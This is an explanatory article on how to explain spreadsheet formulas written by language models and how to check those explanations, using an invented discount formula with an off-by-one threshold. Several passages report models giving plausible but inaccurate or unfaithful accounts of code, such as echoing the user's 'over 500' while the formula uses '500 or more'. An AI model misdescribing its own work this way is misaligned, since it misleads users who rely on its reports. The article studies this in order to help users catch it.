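# How to explain a formula written by a language model, and how to tell whether the explanation is true

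## What there is to explain about a generated formula

A spreadsheet formula is a small program that sits in one cell, reads values from other cells and returns a result. Until recently, anyone who wanted a formula had to write it or find someone who could. Now it is also common to get one from a large language model, a program that learns from very large collections of text to predict how a text continues. A user of Microsoft 365 Copilot or Gemini in Google Sheets, both listed in *A Compact Formula-Aware Spreadsheet Abstraction for Large Language Models* (2026), types a request in ordinary language and gets a formula back. The model works from a prompt, which usually includes more than the request, such as the table's headings, some sample data or the earlier conversation. The model can also write ordinary language, so the user can ask it to explain the formula, but it isn't obvious what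 that explanation should cover.

### A discount formula with one wrong row

The following example is invented, so no model wrote the formula and no study used it. A shop keeps its orders in a spreadsheet, with order amounts in column B and customer types in column C. A user asks a model, "For each order over 500 from a returning customer, give a 10% discount; cap the discount at 100." The model returns a formula for row 2, and the user copies it down column D.

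`=IF(AND(B2>=500,C2="Returning"),MIN(B2*0.1,100),0)`

If the amount is at least 500 and the customer type is "Returning", the formula returns a tenth of the amount or 100, whichever is smaller. Otherwise, it returns 0.

| Row | Amount (B) | Customer type (C) | Formula's result (D) | Discount the user asked for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 800 | Returning | 80 | 80 |
| 3 | 500 | Returning | 50 | 0 |
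| 4 | 1400 | Returning | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 900 | New | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 620 | (blank) | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 499 | Returning | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 300 | New | 0 | 0 |

Row 3 is wrong. The user wanted a discount on orders "over 500", the formula grants one from 500 upwards, and a customer who spent exactly 500 gets 50 that nobody meant to give away. The other six rows look fine, so a glance down column D would probably turn up nothing odd. (Row 6 is a softer case. The customer type is missing, the request doesn't cover that, and the formula returns the same 0 as for a new customer.)

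### How the model writes the formula

The model produces the formula as text, from left to right, each piece depending on the text before it. Liang, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *TableTalk*, their paper on a spreadsheet assistant, use the standard word for this, "autoregressively". The pieces are tokens: a token may be a word, part of a word, a number or a symbol or two. At each step the model takes the prompt together with everything it has written so far and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software that runs the model picks one token, adds it to the text and starts the next step, until the model produces a token that marks the end. If the formula consists of the tokens t₁ to tₙ, its probability given the prompt is a product with one factor per step:

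P(formula | prompt) = P(t₁ | prompt) × P(t₂ | prompt, t₁) × … × P(tₙ | prompt, t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

The mistake in row 3 comes from one of these steps. After `=IF(AND(B2`, a comparison sign has to come next, and both `>=` and `>` are sensible choices. If the model gives `>=` a probability of 0.58 and `>` a probability of 0.40 (invented numbers), software that always takes the most likely token will write `>=` every time, while software that samples tokens in proportion to their probabilities, as many chat tools do, will write `>` in about four runs out of ten. In those runs, the same request from the same user would produce a correct formula. (If the model's vocabulary has no single token for `>=`, the choice comes one step later, between `=` and `500`.) The rest of the formula continues from whichever sign has been written.

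Nothing in this loop runs the formula. Agents, such as the one Liang and colleagues built, add steps around the loop that act on the spreadsheet and read it back, but the model still writes the formula one token at a time.

*Explainability for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2023) defines a local explanation as an account of how a model reached one particular prediction, such as the next token, and a global explanation as an account of how the model works overall. By that definition, asking why the model wrote this formula raises a couple of dozen local questions or more, one per token. The user of the discount formula would care about only one of them, why the model chose that comparison sign. The words "over 500", the sample row with exactly 500 in it, what the model learned in training about similar phrases, and random sampling could all have affected that choice.

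### Why the user often cannot read it

A user who reads formulas fluently can see without an explanation that `>=` includes 500. Many users don't read formulas fluently, partly because of the notation. Programmers indent ordinary code to show which parts belong to a condition, but a formula is one line of text in one cell. *Metrics-Based Spreadsheet Visualization* (2008) points out that coloured brackets were about the only help readers got with nested formulas.

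Experienced users have this problem too. In *Measuring Spreadsheet Formula Understandability*, Hermans, Pinzger and van Deursen (2012) gave 15 formulas from real financial spreadsheets to 40 employees of a Dutch asset manager, all regular Excel users with an average of 9.4 years of experience. The participants rated how well they understood each formula, explained it in words and listed the cells it depended on. Their explanations were worse for more deeply nested formulas, with a rank correlation of −0.88 (−1 would mean that the two orderings are exactly opposite). They were also worse for formulas that referred to more separate ranges (−0.69), but the number of cells made no significant difference. Hermans and colleagues also report −0.60 for conditionals, but that figure deserves little weight, because their table of formula properties codes one formula that begins with IF as having no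 conditional and two formulas without any IF as having one. The participants' comments on conditionals are probably better evidence. One said of IFs and lookups, "I still need to look twice when I see one". The discount formula has an IF at the top and comparisons nested two levels below it, so it is the kind of formula that gave these participants trouble, though far from the worst.

The participants also overestimated their understanding. For six of the 15 formulas, the median participant claimed to understand the formula well enough to change it, but then named only the cells it refers to directly and missed those it depends on indirectly.

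For text that a model wrote, the closest measurement comes from a study of Python code. In *I Would Have Written My Code Differently*, Zi, Li and colleagues (2025) showed 32 students in a first programming course short functions written by Code Llama, a strong code-writing model for 2024. The students first predicted what a function should return according to its description, then what the code would actually return. They succeeded on 32.5% of the tasks. Half of the functions were wrong by design, and the difficulties Zi and colleagues list include automation bias, the tendency to trust output because a machine produced it. The percentage shouldn't be applied to office workers using Excel, since the students were beginners in Python. But the task resembles the one in row 3, which is to notice that the code does something slightly different from its description.

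Someone who doesn't understand a colleague's spreadsheet can ask the colleague. Srinivasa Ragavan, Sarkar and Gordon (2021), in *Spreadsheet Comprehension*, watched 15 people work with spreadsheets that others had made. The participants spent around 40% of their time looking for information they needed to understand the sheet, often settled for guesses, and in 12 of the 15 cases decided to go back to the author. A generated formula has no such author. The user can ask the model, but its answer is new text, generated by the same token-by-token procedure as the formula. *Anatomy of a Spreadsheet Failure*, a 2026 analysis of spreadsheet disasters, raises the concern that structure becomes harder to inspect when people generate formulas instead of understanding them. Reuse makes the problem worse, because copying a wrong formula to other rows repeats the error.

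### What does it compute, and why this one?

A user who says "Explain this formula" may want to know either what the formula computes or why the model wrote it instead of another.

What the formula computes depends only on the formula and the rules of the spreadsheet program, so someone can work it out without knowing that a language model wrote it. Why the model wrote it depends on the prompt and the model, and nobody can work that out from the formula alone. For example, two models could produce identical copies of the discount formula, one because its training examples tend to pair "over" with `>=`, and the other because an order of exactly 500 in the sample data influenced it. The same account of what the formula computes would be correct for both models, but each would need a different account of why it wrote the formula.

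There is some evidence that people ask the second question unprompted. In *Investigating Explainability of Generative AI for Code through Scenario-based Design* (Sun, Agarwal and colleagues, 2022), 43 software professionals in nine workshops wrote down what they would want to know about a code-writing model. Their questions fell into eleven categories. "Why did it produce this?" was the seventh most frequent, and mostly came up when an output looked surprising or suspicious. None of the categories was "what does this code do?", perhaps because nearly all the participants wrote software or analysed data for a living and were looking at short functions. A spreadsheet user faced with a nested IF may well ask both questions, starting with what the formula does.

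Each question has its own standard for a good answer. An explanation is accurate if it correctly describes what the formula computes, which anyone can check by running the formula on suitable values. It is faithful if it correctly describes what led the model to write this formula, and only experiments on the model or its prompt can test that. The word "faithful" comes from research on explaining language models in general. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) applies it to an explanation that accurately represents the reasoning process behind a model's prediction. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes a definition by the researcher Oana-Maria Camburu, who distinguishes this from giving a correct argument for the answer, because the model may have reached the answer another way.

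An explanation can meet either standard and fail the other. Suppose the model explains the discount formula like this: "Returning customers get 10% off orders of 500 or more, up to 100. I chose 500 or more because your table contains an order of exactly 500." A test run will confirm that the first sentence is true. Suppose someone then removes row 3, the order of exactly 500, from the prompt, repeats the request many times, and finds that `>=` appears exactly as often as before. The row made no difference, so the stated reason is false, and the explanation is accurate but not faithful.

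Suppose instead that the model writes, "I took the threshold from your words 'over 500', so only orders above 500 get the discount." This explanation is faithful about where the threshold came from, because experiments show that changing the request to "over 800" changes the threshold to 800, while other changes to the request don't affect it. But the explanation is inaccurate about the threshold's effect, because an order of exactly 500 also gets the discount.

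The two failures do different damage. An inaccurate explanation leads the user to accept a formula that does something else. An unfaithful one sends the user to the wrong place for a repair. After reading the first of these two explanations, a user might well delete the order of 500 from the sample data and ask again, and would get the same mistake back. (An accurate explanation can of course describe a wrong formula. "Orders of 500 or more" is an accurate description of a formula that breaks the user's rule, and it gives an attentive user what they need to catch the error.)

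Researchers call an explanation plausible if it sounds right, which is different from meeting either standard. Jacovi and Goldberg's main complaint is that people confuse plausibility with faithfulness. They argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by looking at an explanation, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) conjectures that the two diverge because the training that makes models helpful rewards answers people like, which may work against faithful accounts of the model's own behaviour.

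An explanation's accuracy is easy to check, because the formula can be run. Its faithfulness is harder to check, because nobody can observe a model's reasoning directly and compare the explanation with it, so every test measures some stand-in. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a doctoral thesis by a different Sun (2026), describes the choice of stand-in as an open problem, with verdicts that can change from one task or model to another. Jacovi and Goldberg had already proposed asking how faithful an explanation is, for which model and on which inputs, instead of whether it is faithful.

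### Thorne's proposal for spreadsheets

Thorne (2024), in *Understanding and Evaluating Trust in Generative AI and Large Language Models*, sets out a framework for deciding how far to trust spreadsheet formulas generated by a model. It covers transparency, dependability (whether the formula is reliable and free of bias) and user feedback. Transparency divides into explainability and visibility. Explainability means that the user gets a clear account of the logic behind a formula. Thorne names two ways to provide this account, step-by-step explanations and highlighting of the key factors that influenced the formula. Visibility means that the user can inspect the algorithms and the model's architecture, training data and parameters. Thorne concedes that some of this is unknowable, because neural networks are black boxes.

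The division usefully separates explaining one formula from disclosing a whole system. A spreadsheet user could have all of a model's parameters and still not understand row 3. But explainability, as Thorne describes it, covers the user's questions about both what the formula computes and why the model wrote it. A step-by-step explanation, which goes through the parts of the formula in order, mainly answers the "what" question, while highlighting the factors that influenced the formula answers the "why" question. One kind of explanation can succeed where the other fails, and the framework has no separate test for each.

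Thorne also suggests that users can ask for explanations in the prompt. That works for a step-by-step account, which the user can check against the formula no matter how the account was produced. Asking for the influencing factors assumes that a model can report what influenced it, and Advait Sarkar, one of the researchers behind the spreadsheet-reading study, has argued that models cannot explain themselves. Thorne's suggestion of asking for a confidence figure for each formula has the same problem. The model does compute probabilities as it writes, but a percentage it gives on request is more generated text and need not match them. Even the real probabilities would only measure how likely the model was to write these tokens, and in the invented numbers above, the wrong sign was more likely than the right one.

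Thorne calls the proposals "simply a starting point", and the paper reports no experiments on them, with either models or users. A later paper, *Large Language Models for Spreadsheets* (2025), set out to benchmark how reliably various models produce formulas. It would take separate experiments to find out whether a step-by-step explanation or a set of highlights would have helped anyone find the mistake in row 3.

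## Writing a step-by-step explanation

To explain a formula step by step, the writer splits it into its nested parts, orders them from the inside out, and gives each part a name, a plain description and its value on a few real rows. A person, a language model or an ordinary program can do this, though the resulting texts differ a good deal.

### Taking the discount formula apart

A spreadsheet program starts by parsing the formula, which means working out which parts sit inside which others. The result is a tree. For the discount formula it looks like this:

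```
IF
├─ AND
│  ├─ B2 >= 500
│  └─ C2 = "Returning"
├─ MIN
│  ├─ B2 * 0.1
│  └─ 100
└─ 0
```

The program can compute the two comparisons and the multiplication directly from the cells, but AND, MIN and IF depend on the results of the parts inside them. One workable reading order is therefore the comparisons, AND, the multiplication, MIN, and finally IF, though the multiplication could also come first because it doesn't depend on the comparisons. The written formula starts with IF, which the reader has to keep in mind until the last bracket.

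Six steps is a lot for such a short formula. The table below merges the comparisons with AND and puts each intermediate result in a helper column, an extra column that shows the value of one part of the formula. The formula in column D then only has to combine these values.

| Column | Formula in row 2 | What it computes | Row 3 | Row 4 | Row 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E, Qualifies | `=AND(B2>=500,C2="Returning")` | TRUE if the amount is 500 or more and the customer type is "Returning" | TRUE | TRUE | FALSE |
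| F, Raw discount | `=B2*0.1` | A tenth of the amount | 50 | 140 | 90 |
| G, Capped discount | `=MIN(F2,100)` | The raw discount or 100, whichever is smaller | 50 | 100 | 90 |
| D, Discount | `=IF(E2,G2,0)` | The capped discount if the order qualifies, otherwise 0 | 50 | 100 | 0 |

In row 3, the helper columns show TRUE, 50 and 50. The arithmetic is correct, because 50 is a tenth of 500 and below the cap, so the mistake has to be in the column that shows TRUE. But nothing in the sheet marks that TRUE as wrong, so the user still has to look at the 500 next to it and remember asking for "over 500".

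The headings can also mislead. "Qualifies" comes from the user's rule, so a TRUE under it seems to confirm that an order of 500 earns a discount. A heading like "500 or more, and Returning" is uglier, but it shows what the formula tests, so the user can compare it with the request.

Helper columns also compute values that the original formula skips. The customer in row 5 is new, so IF returns 0 without computing the raw discount of 90. This is usually harmless. But if a new customer's amount were the text "n/a", the original formula would return 0 while the raw-discount column showed an error, and the reader might look for a problem that the formula doesn't have.

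Users who don't want extra columns can name the parts inside the formula with LET, a function in both Excel and Google Sheets. LET takes one or more names, each followed by the expression it stands for, and then a final expression that uses the names.

`=LET(qualifies,AND(B2>=500,C2="Returning"),raw_discount,B2*0.1,capped_discount,MIN(raw_discount,100),IF(qualifies,capped_discount,0))`

The names stay with the formula when someone copies it, but the intermediate values are hidden. To see one, the user can temporarily replace the final expression with that value's name. In row 3, `qualifies` gives TRUE, and `raw_discount` and `capped_discount` both give 50.

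Both rewrites are new formulas, so a model that produces them can make new mistakes. It could also write `>` in the LET version, which would correct row 3 and hide the error in the original formula.

### Where the words come from

The easiest way to get descriptions is to ask a model for them. In this invented example, a model explains the discount formula: "This formula rewards loyal customers. It checks whether a returning customer has spent over 500, takes 10% of the amount and limits the discount to 100."

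The explanation reads well and includes the formula's purpose, a loyalty discount, which the formula itself doesn't state. But it is wrong about row 3. When a model explains a formula it has just written, the words "over 500" are still in the conversation, and the model may repeat them instead of describing the comparison sign in the formula.

An ordinary program can write the description from fixed templates. Each kind of part in the tree has a phrase with gaps, such as "… is at least …" for `>=`, or "the smaller of … and …" for MIN. The program fills the gaps starting with the innermost parts and replaces cell references with column headings. The discount formula becomes: "If Amount is at least 500 and Customer type is 'Returning', then the smaller of Amount times 0.1 and 100; otherwise 0."

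If the translation rules are right, this text can't misstate the formula, because every phrase comes from a part of the tree. If a rule is wrong, for example because someone wrote "is over" for `>=`, the program will misdescribe every formula that uses that sign. A programmer only has to fix the rule once, though. The text is also stiff and leaves out the formula's purpose, so a reader has to work out that "Amount times 0.1" is a 10% discount and that "the smaller of" imposes a cap. Someone also has to write a template for every function, whereas a model will attempt to explain any formula.

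An explanation can also consist mostly of intermediate values, with very few words, as in the helper columns. The spreadsheet program calculates these values, so they are right for the rows shown, but they cover only those rows. If the table had no order of exactly 500, none of the intermediate values would look odd, even though the formula would be just as wrong.

### Turning code back into a request

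*What It Wants Me To Say* (Liu, Sarkar and colleagues, 2023) presents an Excel add-in that used templates to write its descriptions. The add-in combined the user's request and table into a prompt for Codex, an early code-writing model from OpenAI that is no longer available. It then ran the Python code that Codex generated, which the user never saw, and put the result in the sheet.

In their example, a journalist has a table that lists each astronaut's hours in space and missions, with the missions separated by commas. She asks the add-in to "calculate average mission length". Codex's code divides the hours by the number of times "STS", the prefix of some mission names, appears in the list of missions. The add-in describes this in two steps. The first adds a new column for the mission length, and the second fills it by dividing the hours in space by the number of times "STS" appears in the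 missions column.

Some cells in the new column are empty because those astronauts flew no mission with "STS" in its name. The journalist reads the second step, sees that it counts only STS missions, changes it to count the commas and add 1, and sends the edited steps back as a new request. The description is more useful here than the empty cells. The astronaut Joseph Acaba spent 3,307 hours in space on two missions, only one of them an STS mission, so the faulty code would give him 3,307 hours per mission instead of 1,653.5. Someone looking only for empty cells would miss this error, just as someone glancing down the discount column would miss the one in row 3.

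The add-in produces the two steps by parsing the Python and translating it into a simpler representation in which every part has a type, such as a column or a piece of text. The types matter because the same Python notation can mean different things. Square brackets can pick out a column of the table or the first character of a name, and the templates use different phrases for the two. A chain of operations on one thing becomes a series of instructions, while an operation that combines two things, such as a division, becomes a single phrase.

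Liu and colleagues call this design grounded abstraction matching. "Abstraction matching" is the user's problem of finding wording, at the right level of detail, that the system will turn into the right code. To help with this, they translate the code back into an editable request that should reliably produce the same code again. They call the request "grounded" because it corresponds to the actual code and starts from something the user wanted. In the request for the discount formula, a user could change "at least 500" to "more than 500" and submit the edited version.

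The researchers say they did not set out to explain the model's output, and they don't address why the model wrote one thing instead of another. Their text has to work as a command, which sometimes conflicts with making it clear to the reader. "String", programmers' term for text, guides Codex well but means nothing to many spreadsheet users, so the researchers chose "text" after checking that Codex understood it. Positions in lists were harder because Python counts from zero, so the add-in adds 1 to a position before showing it to the user and subtracts 1 before sending it back.

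To test the design, Liu and colleagues generated code from a request, translated the code into a grounded request, and generated code again from that. They used 126 requests based on Stack Overflow questions and 191 from participants in their user study. In both sets, the two pieces of code gave the same output about 85% of the time. The other 15% aren't necessarily errors in the descriptions, because a description can be correct without working reliably as a request. Codex may have misread some of them, and a current model might do better.

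### Showing the values

Microsoft presented two research prototypes in 2023 for checking spreadsheet calculations, ColDeco and FxD. Both show intermediate values.

Ferdowsi, Williams and colleagues, in *ColDeco*, combine helper columns with template descriptions like those of Liu and colleagues. In their main example, a user has a table of eleven people and asks for a column of initials. Codex writes Python that, in simplified notation, amounts to this:

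`Abbreviation = First[0] + Middle[0] + Last[0]`

Here `[0]` picks the first character and `+` joins pieces of text. Two of the eleven people have no middle name, and for them the code returns nothing, not even their other two initials. ColDeco describes the result as the first characters of the three name columns, joined together. That description is accurate, and the user in the example finds it sensible, but it omits what happens when a cell is empty.

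The user can then click "Expand" to split the calculation at its outermost operation. Python joins from left to right, so the outermost operation is the second `+`:

```
helper1 = First[0] + Middle[0]
helper2 = Last[0]
Abbreviation = helper1 + helper2
```

Each helper becomes a column in the sheet. Templates replace the placeholder names with "1st letter of Last Name" and the less helpful "text concatenation". The last-name column is correct in every row, but "text concatenation" shows a red EMPTY for the two people without a middle name. Expanding that column produces one column for the first initial and another for the middle initial, which shows that the missing middle initials cause the error.

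The algorithm can keep splitting an expression as long as some part of it produces a column whose values vary and that isn't already in the table. `Last[0]` contains only an existing column and a constant, so the splitting stops there. When the code applies an explicit function to each row, the algorithm splits that function's body and wraps each piece in its own function. ColDeco also keeps the original expression, so the user can hide the helper columns again.

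The same rule would split the discount formula into AND and MIN at the first click, with no column for the constant 0. Further clicks would add columns for the two comparisons and the multiplication, making five helper columns instead of three. The user would start with the final result and open up only the parts that looked suspicious, which is the reverse of the inside-out reading order. (ColDeco also picks out an example row for each distinct way the code behaves.)

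Drosos, Wilson and colleagues, in *FxD*, work with spreadsheet formulas directly, whether or not a model wrote them. FxD lists the steps of the calculation below the formula, each step replacing some parts with their values. By its rules, row 3 would look roughly like this:

```
=IF(AND(B3>=500,C3="Returning"),MIN(B3*0.1,100),0)
=IF(AND(500>=500,"Returning"="Returning"),MIN(500*0.1,100),0)
=IF(AND(TRUE,TRUE),MIN(50,100),0)
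=IF(TRUE,50,0)
=50
```

The second line contains `500>=500`, which probably shows the mistake more plainly than any of the other methods. To build the list, FxD's interpreter records the value of every part of the formula, and the tool then groups the parts into steps by their distance from the ends of the tree's branches. Drosos and colleagues considered showing one step at a time but chose to show them all, so that users could go straight to the step they cared about. When the user points at a step, colours link each part to its value. If a cell in the formula contains its own formula, the user can expand that too. The steps update as the user edits, so changing `>=` to `>` would turn the comparison into `500>500` and the result into 0.

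### What Excel, Google Sheets and the add-ins offer

As of late 2026, the AI features in commercial spreadsheets explain formulas in the model's own words. None of the makers advertises descriptions generated from templates.

In Excel, a user selects a cell with a formula, clicks the Copilot icon next to it and chooses "Explain this formula". In *Explain Formulas with Copilot*, Microsoft's announcement of the feature, Tal (2025) describes a card on the grid that explains the formula function by function, using the workbook's data, and says it can explain any Excel formula. The feature only explains formulas already in the workbook, and a separate part of Copilot writes and repairs formulas. Microsoft's *Understand formulas with Copilot in Excel* recommends the feature particularly for large or inherited workbooks. Copilot has also worked in read-only workbooks since November, according to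 TecnoAndroid's *Excel, Copilot arriva nella contabilità e nelle tabelle pivot* (2026). A written explanation is useful there because the user can't save helper columns.

These features are separate from COPILOT(), a worksheet function that put a model's answers into cells. TechRadar's *Microsoft is dropping its Excel Copilot function after only a year* (2026) gives the function's removal date as 14 September and says the side panel and floating button will stay. To see intermediate values, Excel users can still use the much older Evaluate Formula command, which works through a formula one step at a time without a language model.

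Gemini in Google Sheets can return a complex formula with a step-by-step explanation (Google, 2025). If it leaves out the explanation, the user can ask for one in the next message. It can also offer several formulas for one task. Since June, users have been able to click on a formula error to get an explanation and a corrected formula (Google, 2026), but this wouldn't help with row 3, where the formula returns 50 instead of an error. Google's help page for Gemini in Sheets also lists a "Show code" button, which shows the code behind an output without explaining it. *Gemini in Google Sheets is getting faster, smarter, and easier to trust* (Sood, 2026) describes a newer feature that adds web sources to cells Gemini has filled in. These sources support the values in the cells but don't explain formulas.

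The add-ins from Anthropic and OpenAI put their models in a sidebar. Anthropic's *Use Claude for Excel* suggests asking Claude to explain formulas or walk through the calculation behind a number, and its answers link to the cells they mention. OpenAI's product page, *ChatGPT for Excel and Google Sheets*, says its add-in also links to cells, and one sample prompt asks for a plain-language explanation of a formula and a clearer alternative if needed. Both companies tell users to check the output. Anthropic advises against using Claude for audit-critical calculations without verification, and OpenAI's help page for the add-in warns that outputs may be incomplete or incorrect.

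Cell links let a model-written explanation include real values, but only those stored in cells. An explanation of D3 can link to B3 and C3, which contain 500 and "Returning", but not to the TRUE that `B3>=500` returns inside the formula. To link to that result, someone would first have to calculate it in its own column.

### How fine, for whom, and what to ask for

Very small steps overwhelm the reader. Some participants in the ColDeco study complained of this when the helper columns multiplied, and one wanted to select part of the formula and get a helper column for that part alone. Very large steps hide mistakes, because a description like "Checks whether the order qualifies" is true of the discount formula but doesn't help a user check row 3. A reasonable compromise is one step for each decision in the user's request. The discount request contains four: the threshold, the customer type,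 the rate and the cap. The three helper columns above combine the threshold and the customer type, so a user who distrusts the TRUE in row 3 would have to split that column further.

The right vocabulary depends on the reader. A shopkeeper will probably prefer "Amount" to `B2`, while someone auditing the workbook needs the cell references to navigate it. A model can use either on request, and Google's help page suggests asking for an explanation of a spreadsheet "like I'm five years old". But a very simple explanation is likely to lose the difference between "over 500" and "500 or more", which is the detail the user of the discount formula needs.

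An explanation should state whether the limit itself counts, because people can interpret words like "over", "after" and "from" differently. In one of Liu and colleagues' study tasks, the researchers counted a house built in 1970 as built "after 1970", and thought that participants who left it out had slightly misread the task.

A prompt for the discount formula could read: "Explain the formula in D3 from the innermost part outwards. Quote each part exactly, then describe it using the column headings. For every comparison, say whether it includes the limit. Add a helper column with a formula for each part."

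The last sentence calls for formulas because a value in the model's answer is only generated text unless the model used a tool to calculate it. If the model writes `=B3>=500` into a cell, the spreadsheet program computes the TRUE value. Microsoft's *What is Copilot in Excel?* describes an editing mode, in which Copilot changes the workbook directly, and a chat mode, which keeps its answers in the chat. Writing formulas into cells requires the editing mode. It is safer to add the columns in a copy of the workbook.

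It may also help to ask in a new conversation that doesn't contain the original request. The model then can't copy "over 500" from the user and has to describe the `>=` it finds in the formula. It also can't know the purpose, so the user may want to ask about that separately and treat the answer as a guess. (Asking for the steps before the formula exists is a different matter, since the steps could then influence the formula.)

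The model also needs any other formulas that this one depends on. Suppose the shop moves its threshold to a settings sheet, where a cell calculates it from last year's average order, and the formula now tests `B2>=Settings!B1`. A tool that sends only values would give the model the number 500 without the calculation behind it. *A Compact Formula-Aware Spreadsheet Abstraction for Large Language Models* describes a basic tool of this kind, which has the model select the ranges it needs and then sends their values. The paper lists the missing formulas as a weakness of such tools and argues that including them could improve answers to questions about formulas.

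## Checking the explanation against the formula

Suppose the model writes the discount formula and then explains it in the same conversation: "Returning customers get 10% off orders of more than 500, up to a maximum discount of 100." The model has again repeated the user's wording instead of describing the `>=`. A user would naturally compare the explanation with the request and find that they match. This kind of explanation may do more harm than none, because it seems to confirm that the formula does what the user wanted.

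The user therefore has to compare the explanation with the formula. Four ways of doing this require little skill at reading formulas, but each misses something.

### Rows at the limits

The simplest check is to run the formula on rows chosen to expose errors. In a copy of the sheet, the user enters values just below, exactly at and just above each limit in the formula. The discount formula has a limit at 500 and another at 1,000, where a tenth of the amount reaches the cap. The user then adds blanks and values of the wrong type. It helps to write down the result the explanation predicts before looking at the formula's result, because people easily reinterpret a vague explanation once they know the answer.

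| Amount | Customer type | Discount predicted from the explanation | Formula's result in Excel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 499 | Returning | 0 | 0 |
| 500 | Returning | 0 | 50 |
| 501 | Returning | 50.1 | 50.1 |
| 999 | Returning | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| 1000 | Returning | 100 | 100 |
| 1001 | Returning | 100 | 100 |
| (blank) | Returning | 0 | 0 |
| 300, stored as text | Returning | 0 | 30 |
| 800 | "Returning" followed by a space | 80 | 0 |

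The second row contradicts "more than 500". The row with 300 stored as text shows a problem that few explanations would mention. When Excel compares text with a number, it treats the text as larger, so the text "300" passes the test `>=500`. Excel then converts the text to a number for the multiplication, so an order of only 300 gets a discount of 30.

This check covers only the rows that someone thought to include. The user should take the limits from the formula rather than the explanation, which may have left out a whole condition. Some limits are in other cells. A formula that uses today's date can pass the check now and behave differently next month.

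Software can do some of this checking. Kang, Milliken and Yoo (2024), in *Identifying Inaccurate Descriptions in LLM-generated Code Comments via Test Execution*, propose "document testing" for comments on Java code. A model writes small tests based on the comment, and the computer runs them on the code. According to one comment in their collection, the code would give an error whenever a certain input wasn't positive, but it returned "not a number" instead, so a test based on that comment would fail. In their experiments, the code passed clearly more tests when the comment was accurate than when it misdescribed the code's behaviour.

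Asking a model whether the comment matched the code worked much worse. Kang and colleagues tried nine existing methods on 141 comments, including asking GPT-3 that question, and found no statistically significant relationship between any method's results and the comments' accuracy. GPT-3 is old, and a current model may judge better, but running a test doesn't depend on the model's judgement of its own text.

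### One step at a time

The user can also use helper columns to compare each step in the explanation with the value the spreadsheet computes for it. If the explanation is right that an order must be more than 500, the comparison in row 3, where the order is exactly 500, should give FALSE, but a helper column with `=B3>=500` gives TRUE.

Helper columns can reveal errors that don't show in the final result. Suppose the table also contains an order of exactly 500 from a new customer. The formula returns 0 because the customer is new, which is consistent with the explanation. But the helper column for the amount shows TRUE where the explanation implies FALSE. If no returning customer in the table had spent exactly 500, only the helper column would reveal the mistake.

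An explanation can be right about a formula's result even if its steps don't match the formula's. A model might describe the discount as "10% of the first 1,000", which always gives the same discount as taking a tenth of the order and capping the result at 100. For the order of 1,400 in row 4, someone following that description would limit the amount to 1,000 before multiplying, whereas the formula computes 140 and then reduces it to 100.

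The check can't test steps that the explanation omits or describes too vaguely for a reader to predict a value. Copying the parts of the formula into the helper columns is safer than letting a model retype them.

### A second explanation from a fresh session

For the third check, the user asks for a second explanation in a new conversation and compares it with the first. If the model writes "B2 is at least 500", the two explanations differ on the limit, and running the formula on an order of 500 will show which is right.

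A fresh session doesn't guarantee an accurate explanation, though. Khatib, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Using Mutation-Analysis to Examine an LLM's Ability to Summarize Code*, made small changes to Python programs and asked models to explain the programs in plain English, using a fresh session each time. GPT-4 often described what the code looked as if it should do. After one change, a function called `get_min` returned the last element of a list instead of the first, and GPT-4 still described it as returning the smallest element. Another function printed the contents of customers' shopping carts, but the researchers had left the label "Wallet: " in place, and GPT-4 described the output as wallet balances. There was no request to echo in these cases, so the model probably relied on names, labels and familiar patterns. (The study didn't include explanations from the session that wrote the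 code, so it can't show how much a fresh session helps.)

*When Names Disappear* (Le, Pham and colleagues, 2025) measured how much models rely on names by replacing the names in Python code with uninformative ones. GPT-4o's summaries of whole classes, which are larger units of code, scored 87.3 out of 100 with the original names and 58.7 without them. On competitive-programming solutions, where most names are already very short, the score fell only from 73.4 to 70.1. GPT-4o also did the scoring, and the criteria included whether a summary captured the code's purpose and whether it was faithful to the code. Summaries that missed the purpose often narrated the code line by line, which is poor documentation but quite useful for checking a formula. A user whose formula contains a LET name such as `over_500` should therefore change it to something like `test1` before asking for the second explanation.

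The user can also borrow Khatib and colleagues' method by changing `>=` to `>` in a copy of the formula and asking for an explanation of the copy in another fresh session. If both explanations state the limit in the same words, at least one is wrong or too vague to help.

If the same model wrote both the first and second explanations, their agreement is weak evidence that they are correct, because the model may have misread the same part of the formula twice. Using a different model for the second explanation should help somewhat, but two models can also tend to make the same mistakes.

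### A round trip from formula to words and back

In a round trip, the user gives a fresh session only the explanation and the table headings, asks for a formula, and runs the new formula next to the original. In the example, "orders of more than 500" might produce this:

`=IF(AND(B2>500,C2="Returning"),MIN(B2*0.1,100),0)`

The two formulas agree on six of the seven rows. In row 3, the original returns 50 and the new one returns 0, so the explanation doesn't describe the original formula, although the new formula is the one the user wanted. If the table had no order of exactly 500, the formulas would agree on every row, so it makes sense to run both on the rows from the first check as well.

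Allamanis, Panthaplackel and Yin (2024), in *Unsupervised Evaluation of Code LLMs with Round-Trip Correctness*, turned this idea into a general measure for code. Others had used round trips before, including Liu and colleagues when they tested their editable Excel requests, but the new measure didn't need any descriptions written by people. For a piece of code x, a model writes several descriptions y, and a model turns each description back into code x̂. The round-trip correctness is the average similarity between the new code and the original:

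RTC(x) = average of sim(x̂, x) over all the descriptions y and the new versions x̂

The similarity can be 1 if the new code passes the original's tests and 0 if it doesn't. On a set of short Python problems, the models scored between 8.3% and 40.2%. Those figures understate how good a longer explanation could be, because Allamanis and colleagues limited each description to 128 characters. A common fault was omitting an important part of the logic. One description left out an outer condition, much as an explanation of the discount formula might leave out the customer type.

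A model can sometimes guess the code without a useful description. To measure this, the researchers replaced the description with an uninformative instruction such as "Implement" and subtracted the resulting score from the RTC to get what they call the lift. In a spreadsheet, the second session might work out the rule from discounts already in column D, so the user should leave those out. The explanation also shouldn't contain the formula itself, because a model can pass by copying it without understanding the description. If the explanation quotes each part of the formula, as the previous section suggested, the user has to delete the quotations first.

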